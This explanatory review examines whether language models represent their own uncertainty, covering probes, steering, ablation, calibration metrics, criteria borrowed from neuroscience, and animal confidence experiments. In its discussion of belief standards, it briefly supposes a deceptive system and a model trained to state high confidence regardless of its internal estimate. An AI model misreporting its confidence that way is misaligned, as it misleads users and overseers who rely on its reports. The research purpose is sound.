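# Correlational and Causal Evidence That Language Models Represent Their Own Uncertainty

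## What does it mean for a language model to represent its own uncertainty?

A large language model is a program that continues text piece by piece. Its wrong answers to questions usually read as smoothly as its right ones, but the numbers it computes internally often differ between the two. Researchers can record these numbers while the model processes a question, fit a simple formula to them, and predict better than chance whether the answer will be right, sometimes before the model has written any of it.

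That result has two possible explanations. The formula may have found an estimate inside the model of how well the model's information settles the question, or it may have found something that only correlates with error. Suppose a model gets most questions about famous novelists right and most questions about minor ones wrong. Any number inside the model that varies with a novelist's fame will then predict the model's mistakes, even if the model contains no estimate of its own ignorance. The formula would score equally well on an ordinary test in either case.

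Which reading is correct matters in practice because a model could truthfully report its own uncertainty only if it holds an estimate of that uncertainty. If it represents only how famous a subject is, training it to "express uncertainty" would teach it to hedge about minor novelists, even when its answers about them are correct.

*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models monitor themselves, found no consensus on what "metacognition" means. Some papers use it for a model's belief that it knows a claim, and others for almost any revision of a first draft. We therefore define our terms before discussing the evidence.

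### Tokens, layers and activations

A model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts them, partly by mixing in information from other positions in the text. An *activation* is the vector $h_i^\ell$ at token position $i$ and layer $\ell$.

A model produces many of these vectors, and each one is long. In LLaMA-3-8B, a small open model, a single vector has 4,096 numbers, according to *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025). *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 62 layers, which produces more than six thousand vectors for a prompt of 100 tokens. With that much to search, it would be surprising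 if nothing correlated with error.

The activation at each token can depend only on that token and the ones before it. The activation at the token just after an answer can therefore reflect the question and the answer, but not a later request for a confidence rating.

At the last layer the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. *Log-probability confidence* is confidence read from the probabilities the model gives to its answer tokens. For an answer of $n$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ the basic quantity is

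$$\log P(\text{answer}) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p(t_k \mid \text{question}, t_1, \dots, t_{k-1}).$$

If a two-token answer gets probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the whole answer has probability 0.72. Longer answers look less probable because more token probabilities are multiplied together, so researchers often average the logarithms of those probabilities instead of adding them. Converted back to a probability, the average for this answer is about 0.85 per token.

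*Verbal confidence* is what the model states in words or numbers when asked. Kumaran and his co-authors, for example, have the model pick one of ten classes ranging from "No chance" to "Almost certain". This statement is ordinary output text, which a model could in principle produce from habits of phrasing learned in training. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) calls verbal confidence explicit and log-probability confidence implicit, and reports that the implicit kind usually separates right answers from wrong ones better.

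### Uncertainty, confidence, correctness and spread

A system's *uncertainty* about a question is the degree to which its information leaves that question open. Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2022), in *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty*, point out that uncertainty is hard to look for in a brain because it is a property of an observer's beliefs, while most of what neuroscientists look for is a property of the world. Their running example is a person who judges the tilt of a striped pattern through visual noise. An experimenter can measure the tilt on the screen, but the person's uncertainty depends on how much the image reveals, on random activity in the person's neurons, and on the assumptions the person uses to interpret the image. Two people looking at the same screen can therefore be uncertain to different degrees, and an experimenter cannot determine either person's uncertainty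 by measuring the screen alone.

One common measure of uncertainty is entropy, $H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$, where $p_j$ is the probability of possibility $j$ given the observer's information. Entropy is zero when one possibility has probability 1, and it grows as the probability spreads out.

*Confidence* is narrower. It is the estimated probability that a given answer or decision is correct. On a question with four options, a system that rules out two and gives the others 50% each has an entropy of 1 bit. A system that gives one option 50% and divides the rest equally among the other three has the same confidence in its top answer, but it is more uncertain overall, with an entropy of about 1.8 bits.

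Whether an answer is correct depends on the world, and the model may have no access to the relevant facts. For example, a model that learned a popular myth in training can repeat it with high confidence. This is a problem for experiments, because most of them train their formula on labels of right and wrong. A formula that learned to spot popular myths would predict errors better than the model's own confidence does, but it would be a worse measure of that confidence.

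The last of the four is the spread of the output distribution, meaning how widely the model scatters probability over the texts it might produce. Spread is easy to compute, but it can be wide even when the model is not uncertain, although people often treat the two as the same. A model that has no doubt about the capital of France may divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris". A model asked to name a fruit will scatter probability over dozens of answers, all of them correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that when many answers are valid, there is no single target text whose probability could be measured, so confidence and correctness both become harder to define. A partial remedy is to sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing, and measure the spread over the groups. This removes the spread caused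 by different wordings of the same answer, but not the spread caused by having many correct answers.

### What "its own" adds

A signal of a model's *own* uncertainty must track what that model knows, not how hard the question is in general. Seo and colleagues divide the information in an activation into a question side and a model side. The question side is whatever any competent reader could extract from the question, such as its topic and format. The model side includes whether this particular model knows the fact it needs.

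Question-side information can be enough to predict many of a model's errors. If a model is strong in science and weak in history, a formula that detects only the topic will predict many of them. If a test mixes two-option questions with open ones, a formula that detects only the format will also do well, because a guess between two options succeeds half the time. Seo et al. also object to a dataset that asks models to recognise unanswerable questions such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" The label is the same for every model, however much it knows about mountains, so a good score demonstrates reading comprehension.

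Difficulty needs the same care. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, separate two kinds. Human difficulty comes from the exam results of large numbers of students. Model difficulty comes from letting one model answer the same question $K$ times and counting successes:

$$\hat{s} = \frac{\text{number of correct answers}}{K}.$$

They could read both from activations and found that the two carried distinct information. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) supports this distinction. It measured how much a small model's sampled answers disagreed, and found heavy overlap between questions that a dataset labelled easy, medium and hard. A formula that recovers a problem's textbook difficulty is therefore not, by itself, evidence about the model.

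A more direct test for private information is to predict one model's errors from *another* model's activations on the same question. If this works as well as using the first model's own activations, those activations contributed nothing special. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports roughly this result for two large models, which predicted each other's success about as well as their own. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue that such a tie proves less than it seems to. Their models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a signal private to one could stand in for a signal private to the other. On questions where the models differed, self-prediction had an advantage for facts but not for mathematics.

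Even a private signal might not be an estimate of uncertainty. For example, a model could encode how often a name occurred in its training text. This signal would differ between models and track each model's knowledge fairly closely. The model could use it to compute its uncertainty, or could leave it unused. Telling these cases apart requires examining how the rest of the model uses the signal, and neuroscientists have developed formal criteria for this.

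### Calibration and ranking

*Calibration* is the agreement between the probabilities a model states and how often its answers are right. If a model assigns 80% to each of 100 answers and 60 are right, it is overconfident by 20 points. If it assigns 60% to each of another 100 answers and only 20 are right, it is overconfident by 40 points on that group. Expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group. In this example it is 30 points, which is very poor.

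Yet the numbers carry real information, since the answers with the higher number are right three times as often. AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures this. It is the chance that a score ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(c^{+} = c^{-}),$$

where $c^{+}$ is the score of the correct answer and $c^{-}$ that of the wrong one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The example has 80 right answers and 120 wrong ones, which make 9,600 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 4,800 of them and ties in 4,000, so the AUROC is (4,800 + 2,000) / 9,600, or 0.71.

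Relabeling the first group 60% and the second 20% makes calibration perfect but leaves the AUROC at 0.71, because the ranking of the answers doesn't change. Conversely, a model that assigns 40% to all 200 answers is perfectly calibrated, since 80 of them are right, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a model at the 0.71 level. To reduce its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, the model must also withhold 52% of its correct answers.

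AUROC does not depend on the scale of a model's estimates, and researchers disagree about whether this is a weakness. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) treats it as a fundamental defect wherever a system has to act on the number itself. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) chooses AUROC for this property because models' stated confidence is often badly scaled. The second position is more useful for asking whether a model represents its uncertainty at all, because a badly scaled estimate is still an estimate. However, neither measure can distinguish an estimate of uncertainty from a signal of how famous the subject of the question is.

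### Reading activations and changing them

A *probe* is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read a quantity from activations. The usual form for a yes-or-no quantity is

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b).$$

The probe multiplies each number in the activation $h$ by a weight, adds the results and a constant $b$, and uses the function $\sigma$ to convert the total to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until the output matches the labels, and the researchers then test the probe on questions it did not train on. If it succeeds, the information is decodable, meaning that it is present in a form that a simple formula can extract.

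A probe can extract information from a model's activations even if nothing in the model does. For problem difficulty, *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) reports that pushing a model's activations along the direction its probe had learned did not change the length of the model's reasoning.

Pushing of that kind is *steering*, which means adding a chosen vector to activations while the model runs:

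$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The strength $\alpha$ scales the vector $v$, and a negative value reverses its direction. A common way to compute $v$ is to average the activations over many high-confidence answers and subtract the average over many low-confidence ones. If stated confidence then rises with $\alpha$ and falls when $\alpha$ is negative, the vector has some effect on whatever produces the statement.

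*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of a model into another to test how they affect its behaviour. In one version, the experimenter first corrupts a run, for instance by overwriting the answer tokens with averages, so that the model can no longer assess its answer and its stated confidence collapses. The experimenter then copies a single activation from an intact run into the same place in the corrupted run. If confidence recovers, that activation was enough to restore it. Another version copies an activation from a run in which the model answered a question with low confidence into a run in which it answered a different question with high confidence. The question and answer in the second run stay the same, so the copied activation must have caused any drop in confidence.

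*Ablation* removes the information at a site. Experimenters often replace the activation with its average over many runs, $h \leftarrow \bar{h}$. Setting it to zero would also erase the information, but might put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. Any odd behaviour could then come from that state rather than from the missing information.

Steering and patching test whether a signal is *sufficient*, meaning that adding or restoring it produces the behaviour. Ablation tests whether a signal is *necessary*, meaning that removing it abolishes the behaviour. Both findings depend on the rest of the model. A patched activation acts through the later layers and may have no effect without them. If a model holds the same information in two places, removing either copy changes little, and the experimenter could wrongly conclude that the model never used it. Kumaran and colleagues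 suggest such redundancy as one reason their ablations only partly disrupted confidence reports.

A signal can pass both tests and still lack *specificity*. Specificity requires that the signal, or the effect of an intervention, reflect uncertainty itself rather than something related to it. For example, a vector might lower stated confidence because it garbles the representation of the answer that later layers receive.

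### First-order and second-order confidence

Psychologists who study decisions distinguish two sources of a confidence signal. *First-order* confidence is read from the signal that produced the answer, while *second-order* confidence comes from a partly separate evaluation of that answer.

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, work out the difference for a person who must say whether a stimulus is moving left or right. Code the truth as $d = +1$ for right and $d = -1$ for left. The person receives a noisy internal sample $X_{act}$, drawn from a normal distribution around $d$, and answers "right" if it is positive. A first-order system takes its confidence from that same sample. With a noise variance of 1 and both directions equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

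$$P(\text{right} \mid X_{act}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2X_{act}}}.$$

A sample of 1.5 gives the answer "right" with 95% confidence, and a sample of 0.05 gives the same answer with 52%. Confidence in the chosen answer can't drop below 50%, because a sample that made left more likely would have produced the answer "left".

In the second-order model, a further sample, $X_{conf}$, feeds the confidence judgment. If a person answers "right" and this second sample is −1.2, Fleming and Daw's equations give a confidence of about 32%, assuming the noise in the two samples is independent. The person can then conclude that the answer was probably a mistake. Confidence based on the second sample alone would be 8%. The person's answer raises it because having said "right" is evidence about the first sample. When the two samples are always identical, the model reduces to the first-order one. Fleming and Daw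 also describe an intermediate case, in which new evidence is added to the original evidence after the choice, and confidence can fall below 50% there too. Error detection therefore shows that the confidence judgment used information beyond the original signal, but doesn't identify that information.

For a language model, log-probabilities are the natural first-order signal. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, draw the consequence for a model that always writes its most probable next token: by that signal, the answer it chose is the best one available. Such a system can still have low confidence. With four options the winner may get only 40%, and the system could truthfully report that it is more likely wrong than right. What it lacks is any separate signal with which to judge that answer wrong and prefer another. (The argument is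 slightly idealised, because choosing the best token at every step does not always produce the most probable whole answer.)

A second-order signal would need further computation over the finished answer. The same paper compares this to the difference between recall and recognition. A person who fails to recall a name may still recognise that the name they gave is wrong. A model could do something similar at the token just after its answer, where it can process the question and the complete answer together. Researchers disagree about whether models do this. Steyvers and Peters suspected that models may not evaluate themselves in this way unless prompted to, while both of the Kumaran papers argue that they do so unprompted.

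Resolving that dispute would not settle whether the signal tracks the model's own knowledge. A first-order readout of log-probabilities could track that knowledge closely, while a second-order evaluation could depend only on how famous the novelist is.

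## What tests separate a representation of uncertainty from a correlate of it?

Neuroscientists face the novelist problem too, often with image contrast. People are less certain about the tilt of a faint striped pattern than of a bold one. Brain activity that varies with contrast will therefore also vary with uncertainty, even if no part of the brain estimates uncertainty. Walker and colleagues reviewed how neuroscientists handle this problem and grouped the field's tests under four criteria, all of which have counterparts for language models.

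### Proxies for uncertainty

An experimenter can set the tilt of a pattern exactly, but not how uncertain an observer is about it, so researchers use proxies for that uncertainty. Some come from the input, such as contrast, which is a crude proxy. A better one is the uncertainty of an ideal observer, a mathematical model that draws the best possible conclusion from the image. Other proxies come from behaviour, such as confidence ratings, response speed, how long an animal waits for a reward, or whether it declines a bet. An input proxy is the same every time the same image appears, so it misses uncertainty from random activity in the observer's neurons. A behavioural proxy can reflect that noise, but people have limited insight into their uncertainty, and other processes can affect what they report.

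Proxies for a language model's uncertainty have similar gaps. Textbook difficulty, an input proxy, is the same for every model. Behavioural proxies include stated confidence, abstention (declining to answer when given the option) and the success rate over repeated attempts. The success rate fails for popular myths, because a model that repeats the same myth every time has a success rate of zero but may have very little uncertainty.

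### Correlational and code-driven studies

Walker and his co-authors distinguish two ways of using a proxy for uncertainty. Their example of the *correlational* approach is a 2012 brain-imaging study by Vilares and colleagues. Participants saw a cloud of dots, either tight or widely scattered, and estimated the centre of the distribution that had produced it. The scatter served as the proxy. The researchers checked every voxel (a small cube of the brain image) for activity that varied with the scatter, and found that activity in the early visual cortex rose with it. They did not have to assume how the brain encodes the location itself.

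Their example of the *code-driven* approach is a 2022 study by Geurts and colleagues, whose participants reported the tilt of a faint striped pattern and how uncertain they were about it. These researchers began with a model of how visual cortex encodes tilt. Each voxel has a typical response to each tilt, and its actual response varies around that value according to a normal distribution. Bayes' rule turns this model around:

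$$p(\text{tilt} \mid \text{activity}) \propto p(\text{activity} \mid \text{tilt})\, p(\text{tilt}).$$

The result is a probability distribution over all possible tilts, given the activity on one trial, and its standard deviation is the decoded uncertainty. The researchers compared this uncertainty with the participants' reports only after decoding it, and the two were positively correlated.

Vilares and colleagues used their proxy to search the brain, whereas Geurts and colleagues used theirs to check a number they had already computed. A search is more likely to succeed by chance, because a correlation in any of many regions counts as a finding. But the code-driven approach of Geurts and colleagues can find uncertainty only where the brain also encodes the thing the uncertainty is about, so it would miss a region that handles uncertainty alone.

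In this framework, "correlational" contrasts with "assumes a neural code", not with "causal". Both studies are correlational in the ordinary sense, because neither team altered anyone's brain activity.

A typical probe on a language model is correlational in both senses. Researchers label answers as right or wrong, then search layers and token positions for activations that predict the labels. Log-probability confidence is the nearest equivalent of a code-driven reading. Researchers who use it assume that the output probabilities encode the model's candidate answers, and they don't need to search. This method would miss a separate, second-order evaluation of the finished answer, much as the code-driven approach would miss a specialised brain region.

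### The four criteria

*Sensitivity* requires that the signal change when uncertainty changes. Activity that differs between faint and bold patterns meets this requirement, and so does a probe that predicts a model's errors on new questions with an AUROC above 0.5. A mere correlate of uncertainty can also meet it, since the activity would differ even if it tracked only contrast, and the probe could predict errors even if it tracked only how famous each question's subject is.

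*Specificity* requires the signal to track uncertainty even when a related feature stays fixed. If contrast is held constant, for example, activity should still vary with the observer's certainty. Bang and Fleming, whose work Walker and colleagues cite, varied two causes of uncertainty about moving dots: the strength of the motion, and how close its direction was to the boundary between two categories. Neural activity still tracked uncertainty when either cause was held fixed.

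The equivalent for a language model is to compare questions about equally famous novelists. Suppose a model correctly answers 80 of 100 questions about famous novelists and 20 of 100 about minor ones. Suppose also that a signal records only whether the novelist is famous. The signal's AUROC is 0.80 over all 200 questions. Within either group, every question gets the same score, so the AUROC falls to 0.5.

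Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, express this difference in terms of information. Adapted to a model, with $u$ for the uncertainty proxy, $h$ for the activation and $n$ for the related feature, their measures are

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{I(u;h)}{H(u)}, \qquad \text{conditional sensitivity} = \frac{I(u;h \mid n)}{H(u \mid n)}.$$

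$H(u)$ is the entropy of the proxy across questions, and $I(u;h)$ is the average amount by which knowing the activation reduces that entropy. In the novelist example, half the answers are right, so the entropy is 1 bit. Knowing whether the novelist is famous lowers it to 0.72 bits, which gives a sensitivity of 0.28. Once fame is fixed, the signal adds no information, so the conditional sensitivity is zero.

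Pohl's team, largely the same people as Walker's, now uses "specificity" to mean the share of the signal's variation that the feature explains. The older meaning is more useful for language models. An activation with thousands of numbers varies for many reasons, and uncertainty might explain little of that variation even if the model represented it perfectly.

A researcher can hold fixed only the features that someone has thought of and measured. *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer* (Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues, 2024) argues that even holding a feature fixed may not rule it out as the explanation. In one experiment it discusses, activity in monkeys' visual cortex still predicted how certain the animals were when contrast was held fixed. The neurons may have represented the monkey's *estimate* of contrast, which can vary from trial to trial when the true contrast doesn't. A later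 brain region could then compute uncertainty from that estimate. Similarly, one of two equally famous novelists might be more familiar to a language model, and matching the questions on measured fame would not remove that difference.

Lippl and colleagues propose that a representation of uncertainty should respond to uncertainty whatever its source. This is a demanding form of the third criterion, *invariance*, which requires the signal to stay the same when other features change but uncertainty does not. A signal that tracks only contrast will reflect uncertainty about a faint pattern but not about a high-contrast pattern covered in visual noise. In a study by Michael and colleagues, people sorted objects sometimes by shape and sometimes by colour, and the same neural signal tracked uncertainty about whichever feature they were sorting by.

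Researchers could train a probe to detect a language model's uncertainty on questions about obscure people, then test it on long arithmetic problems and ambiguous requests. A probe that had learned to detect unfamiliar names should fail on arithmetic, where every digit is familiar. But failure would not prove that the model lacks estimates of its uncertainty. Pohl and colleagues note that a brain may represent the same feature separately for sight and hearing, and a model might likewise have separate estimates for facts and calculations.

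*Functionality*, the fourth criterion, requires that the signal cause behaviour. In the contrast example, the activity must influence how confident the person says they are, or how much weight they give to what they saw. Many studies test only whether the signal and behaviour are correlated. A stricter test holds the image fixed and checks whether decoded uncertainty still predicts behaviour. Differences in the image can't explain any remaining correlation, but something internal that affects both, such as attention, could.

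This stricter version must be adapted for language models, because the same prompt normally produces the same activations. Researchers could instead sample several answers to one question and test whether the signal just after each answer predicts the confidence the model then states. Because the question stays the same, its topic and difficulty cannot explain differences in stated confidence, though the wording and length of the answers still could.

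Walker and colleagues say that claims about representation must ultimately be claims about "the causal structure of information processing in the brain", but they define their first three criteria as statistical relationships because neuroscientists often have only correlational methods. Pohl and colleagues illustrate the difference between correlation and causation with a person deciding whether to eat an apple. Activity from the neurons that represent ripeness may spill over into a neighbouring area. That area then carries information about ripeness and predicts the decision, but the person would choose the same apples without it. Only an intervention can reliably distinguish the two areas. Interventions on brains are difficult, though neuroscientists have performed some in studies of confidence, while interventions on a language model take little effort if its weights are available.

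With an intervention, researchers can also apply the other criteria to the signal's effects. If steering changes stated confidence, they can test whether the answer and tone stay the same, and whether the same vector works on both history and chemistry questions.

### Use, error and coherence

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns three conditions for representation that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept into experiments. The activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

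The first condition requires a successful probe. The second requires an ablation that makes the property harder to read from the activation while leaving other properties roughly unchanged. If the model's output then gets worse, the model was using the information. A single activation carries many properties, so an ablation can damage more than its target. In Harding's example, researchers reduce the information about whether a noun is singular or plural, and the model then gives the singular and plural verb forms roughly equal probability. They conclude that the model was using that information, but the ablation may also have disrupted its analysis of the sentence. When the property is confidence, a researcher would need to check that probes for the topic and the chosen answer give the same readings before and after the ablation. Harding also suggests comparing the ablation's effect with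 that of a random change of the same size.

Under the third condition, something counts as a representation only if it can be wrong. Harding's example is a model that judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. One explanation is that the model represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, researchers would push the activation towards "noun" and see whether the judgment improves. If it does, the model had represented the word's type incorrectly, rather than having no information about word types.

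This condition changes what counts as success for a confidence probe. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 90% confidence to half its answers and 60% to the rest. Of 100 answers, 75 will be right and 25 wrong, including five to which it gave 90%. A probe that read this confidence exactly would predict correctness with an AUROC of only 0.70. A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 on the same answers must be using information that the model's confidence leaves out, as a detector of popular myths would.

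When a model is confident in such a myth, its estimate is mistaken, but the signal is still the model's confidence as long as it functions as confidence in the model's behaviour. Confident errors are therefore especially informative. If the signal represents confidence and is high on a wrong answer, the model should state high confidence and rarely abstain. Neuroscientists use the same logic with ambiguous images. Pohl and colleagues describe an experiment with a picture of a rotating transparent cylinder, which seems to turn first one way and then the other. Activity in a motion area of the brain predicted which direction the observer reported, although the picture was equally consistent with both.

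*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) treats Harding's third condition as redundant for beliefs, since anything that can mark a sentence as true can also mark a false sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein's own criteria are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree. They require accuracy only on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs, and they show that accuracy alone proves little. Earlier researchers had used statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" to train probes to detect whether a model took a statement to be true. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

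*Coherence* is the criterion with no direct counterpart among the neuroscientists' four. It requires a signal's readings to fit together as beliefs should. If the signal gives 70% to "Canberra is the capital of Australia", it should give about 30% to the negation and about 70% to any rewording. Researchers can check this without knowing the right answers, so the test is useful for unsettled questions. But signals for many other properties, such as whether most Westerners believe a statement, would also pass. *Uniformity* resembles invariance in requiring one way of reading the signal to work across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein defend it on practical grounds. A model might track truth in a piecemeal way, but researchers could do little with such a representation.

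They also warn that it is hard to test whether a system uses a belief, because its behaviour also depends on its goals. Honest and deceptive systems both do better with true beliefs, but they say different things. Likewise, a model trained to sound assured might state high confidence whatever its internal estimate. If steering the signal left the model's statements unchanged, researchers should still check whether the model abstained more often.

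Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied the four criteria to language models. Probes detected truth well in large models, and steering along the directions they had learned reliably changed behaviour, but coherence was only moderate. The study tested belief in statements, not confidence in answers. If confidence signals were also only moderately coherent, that would be a real weakness, because a reading that changes with the phrasing partly measures the phrasing and is harder to correct than an estimate that is always too high.

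### Pearl's ladder

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into a ladder of three rungs, with association at the bottom, intervention in the middle and counterfactuals at the top. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies this ladder to research on model internals. Its main rule is that evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one.

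Their running example is a model's refusal of harmful requests, and confidence fits the same pattern. On the first rung, a probe shows that activations and confidence vary together:

$$p(c \mid h) \neq p(c),$$

where $c$ is the confidence the model states. This justifies saying that confidence is decodable at that layer, but not that the layer computes it. Some earlier feature, such as the novelist's fame, could affect both.

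On the second rung, a researcher sets the activation to a chosen value $\tilde h$ and compares $p(c \mid do(h := \tilde h))$ with the ordinary distribution of stated confidence. The *do* means that the researcher set the value rather than just observing it. A difference shows that the intervention changes stated confidence, on average, under the tested conditions. Joshi and colleagues describe a successful steering vector as a "control handle". Such a vector may mix several concepts, or affect stated confidence through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

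Third-rung questions concern a single case, such as whether a model that stated 90% confidence in a wrong answer would have stated less if a particular activation had been different. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a model starts each conversation in the same state, so a researcher can replay the identical prompt with that activation changed, which is impossible with a person. Joshi and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic about this kind of question when they regard third-rung claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Their reason, that such claims depend on what else stays fixed, does apply to the harder question of whether the model would have stated less confidence if it had been *less certain*. To answer that, the researcher must know that the edit changed the model's uncertainty and nothing else relevant, and interventions alone do not solve this specificity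 problem.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence allowed. They scored verbs such as "encodes" as potentially counterfactual language, but accept that this usage may be only a convention of the field. The figure is therefore better evidence of loose wording than of wrong results. "The model encodes its uncertainty" can mean anything from a good AUROC to a claim about how the model works, so readers need to check which test supports it.

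| Test on a language model | What passing shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: a probe predicts success on new questions | The activations carry information related to uncertainty | Whether that information is only topic or fame, and whether the model uses it |
| Specificity: prediction survives with topic, fame and format fixed | Those features do not fully explain the signal | Features nobody measured, including the model's own sense of familiarity |
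| Invariance: one probe works for obscure facts, arithmetic and ambiguity | The signal is common to several sources of uncertainty | Whether the model uses it |
| Coherence: readings agree across rewordings and negations | The signal behaves roughly like a probability | Whose probability it is, since common opinion is also coherent |
| Confident errors: stated confidence follows the signal when the answer is wrong | The signal is more than a detector of correct answers | Whether it causes the statement or shares a cause with it |
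| Steering or patching: changing the signal changes confidence or abstention | The change is sufficient to affect behaviour | Whether the model normally works this way, and what else the change altered |
| Ablation: removing the signal disrupts confidence or abstention | The model's normal behaviour depends on that site | Whether the ablation removed only uncertainty |

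## What have perturbation experiments on brains shown about confidence?

Monkeys and rats cannot rate their confidence on a scale, so researchers infer it from what the animals will give up. But an animal may look uncertain when it has only learned that some images are hard. With a good measure of confidence, researchers can change activity in one part of the brain and see whether confidence changes and whether the choice changes too.

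### Betting and waiting

In a common experiment, a monkey watches a cloud of dots. A fraction of them drift left or right together, and the rest jump about at random. The monkey reports the direction by looking at one of two targets and gets a large reward if it is correct. On some trials, a third target appears after the motion ends. Choosing this "sure bet" always brings a smaller reward. If the small reward is worth 60% as much to the monkey as the large one, the monkey should choose the sure bet whenever its confidence is below 60%. Fetsch, Kiani and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Cortical Microstimulation on Confidence in a Perceptual Decision*, found that two monkeys chose the sure bet most often when the motion was weak or brief.

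A monkey could do this just by learning that weak motion rarely leads to a reward, which is the novelist problem again. The researchers therefore compared trials on which the monkey declined the bet with trials that didn't offer it. At the same motion strength, the monkey was more accurate when it had declined the bet, which would not happen if it considered only the strength of the motion. In an earlier experiment by Kiani and Shadlen, this held even for exact replays of the same dots, so the bet must have depended on something that varied inside the monkey.

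The sure bet has a drawback: a monkey that takes it never reports a direction. In *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014) obtained a choice and a graded measure of confidence on the same trial by making ten rats wait for water. Each rat smelled a mixture of two odours and went to a left or right port, depending on which odour dominated. Water arrived after a random delay of up to eight seconds if the rat was right, and never arrived if it was wrong, so the rat eventually gave up and started a new trial. On 10–15% of correct trials, the researchers withheld the water to measure how long the rat would wait.

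Lak and his co-authors also worked out how long a rat *should* stay. As time passes without water, it becomes less likely that the choice was right. The rat should leave when the reward it expects per second from staying falls to $\kappa$, the rate it could earn by moving on. If the delays follow an exponential distribution with time constant $\tau$, the best waiting time for a rat with confidence $C$ is

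$$t = \tau \ln\left(\frac{C}{1-C} \cdot \frac{1-\kappa\tau}{\kappa\tau}\right).$$

In the experiment, $\tau$ was 1.5 seconds. If $\kappa\tau$ is 0.1, a rat with 60% confidence should wait 3.9 seconds and a rat with 90% confidence should wait 6.6 seconds. If $\kappa\tau$ rises to 0.2, the rat with 90% confidence should wait only 5.4 seconds. A short wait can therefore result from either impatience or low confidence.

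The rats' behaviour fitted the model well. They were more accurate on trials where they waited longer. With easier mixtures, they waited longer after correct choices but gave up sooner after errors. In the model, this happens because a rat gets an easy mixture wrong only when noise pushes its impression of the smell across the boundary between the two answers, and the impression then usually lands close to that boundary, where confidence is low. A rat that had only learned which mixtures were easy would have waited longer for them whether its choice was right or wrong.

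### Neurons that predict correct choices

The first evidence from neurons was correlational. *Metacognition in human decision-making* (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012) reviews two influential examples, including a 2008 study in which Kepecs and colleagues recorded from rats' orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps to evaluate expected outcomes. Neurons there fired differently after right and wrong choices, before the rat learned the outcome, even when the odours were equally hard to classify.

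In 2009 Kiani and Shadlen recorded from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) while monkeys did the dot task with a sure bet. LIP neurons become more active as evidence builds up for looking at a particular target. On trials where the monkey went on to take the sure bet, these neurons fired at a rate midway between their usual rates for a chosen and an unchosen target. Kiani and Shadlen concluded that the same evidence determines both the choice and the confidence in it, so no separate monitoring process is needed.

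Yeung and Summerfield doubted that confidence is settled by the time a choice is made. People are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even at equal difficulty, and they sometimes change their minds after responding, so some of their confidence must come from processing after the choice. They also note that in Kiani and Shadlen's own data, activity between the end of the motion and the eye movement separately influenced the bet.

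A more recent study of LIP closely resembles a probing experiment on a language model. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, reanalysed recordings of 54 to 203 neurons at a time from two monkeys doing the dot task. They trained a logistic regression, the usual form of probe, on activity just before the eye movement to predict whether the choice was correct. It reached an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.57 for a regression on the monkey's gaze position.

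The average firing rate of these neurons would have revealed little, because it reached about the same level before every choice of their preferred target. The information was in the differences between neurons, some of which fired more when the motion was strong and others when the decision had taken a long time. The weights that best predicted correctness differed from those that best predicted the choice. The decoded signal reproduced patterns in human confidence ratings from a similar task, such as lower confidence after slow decisions.

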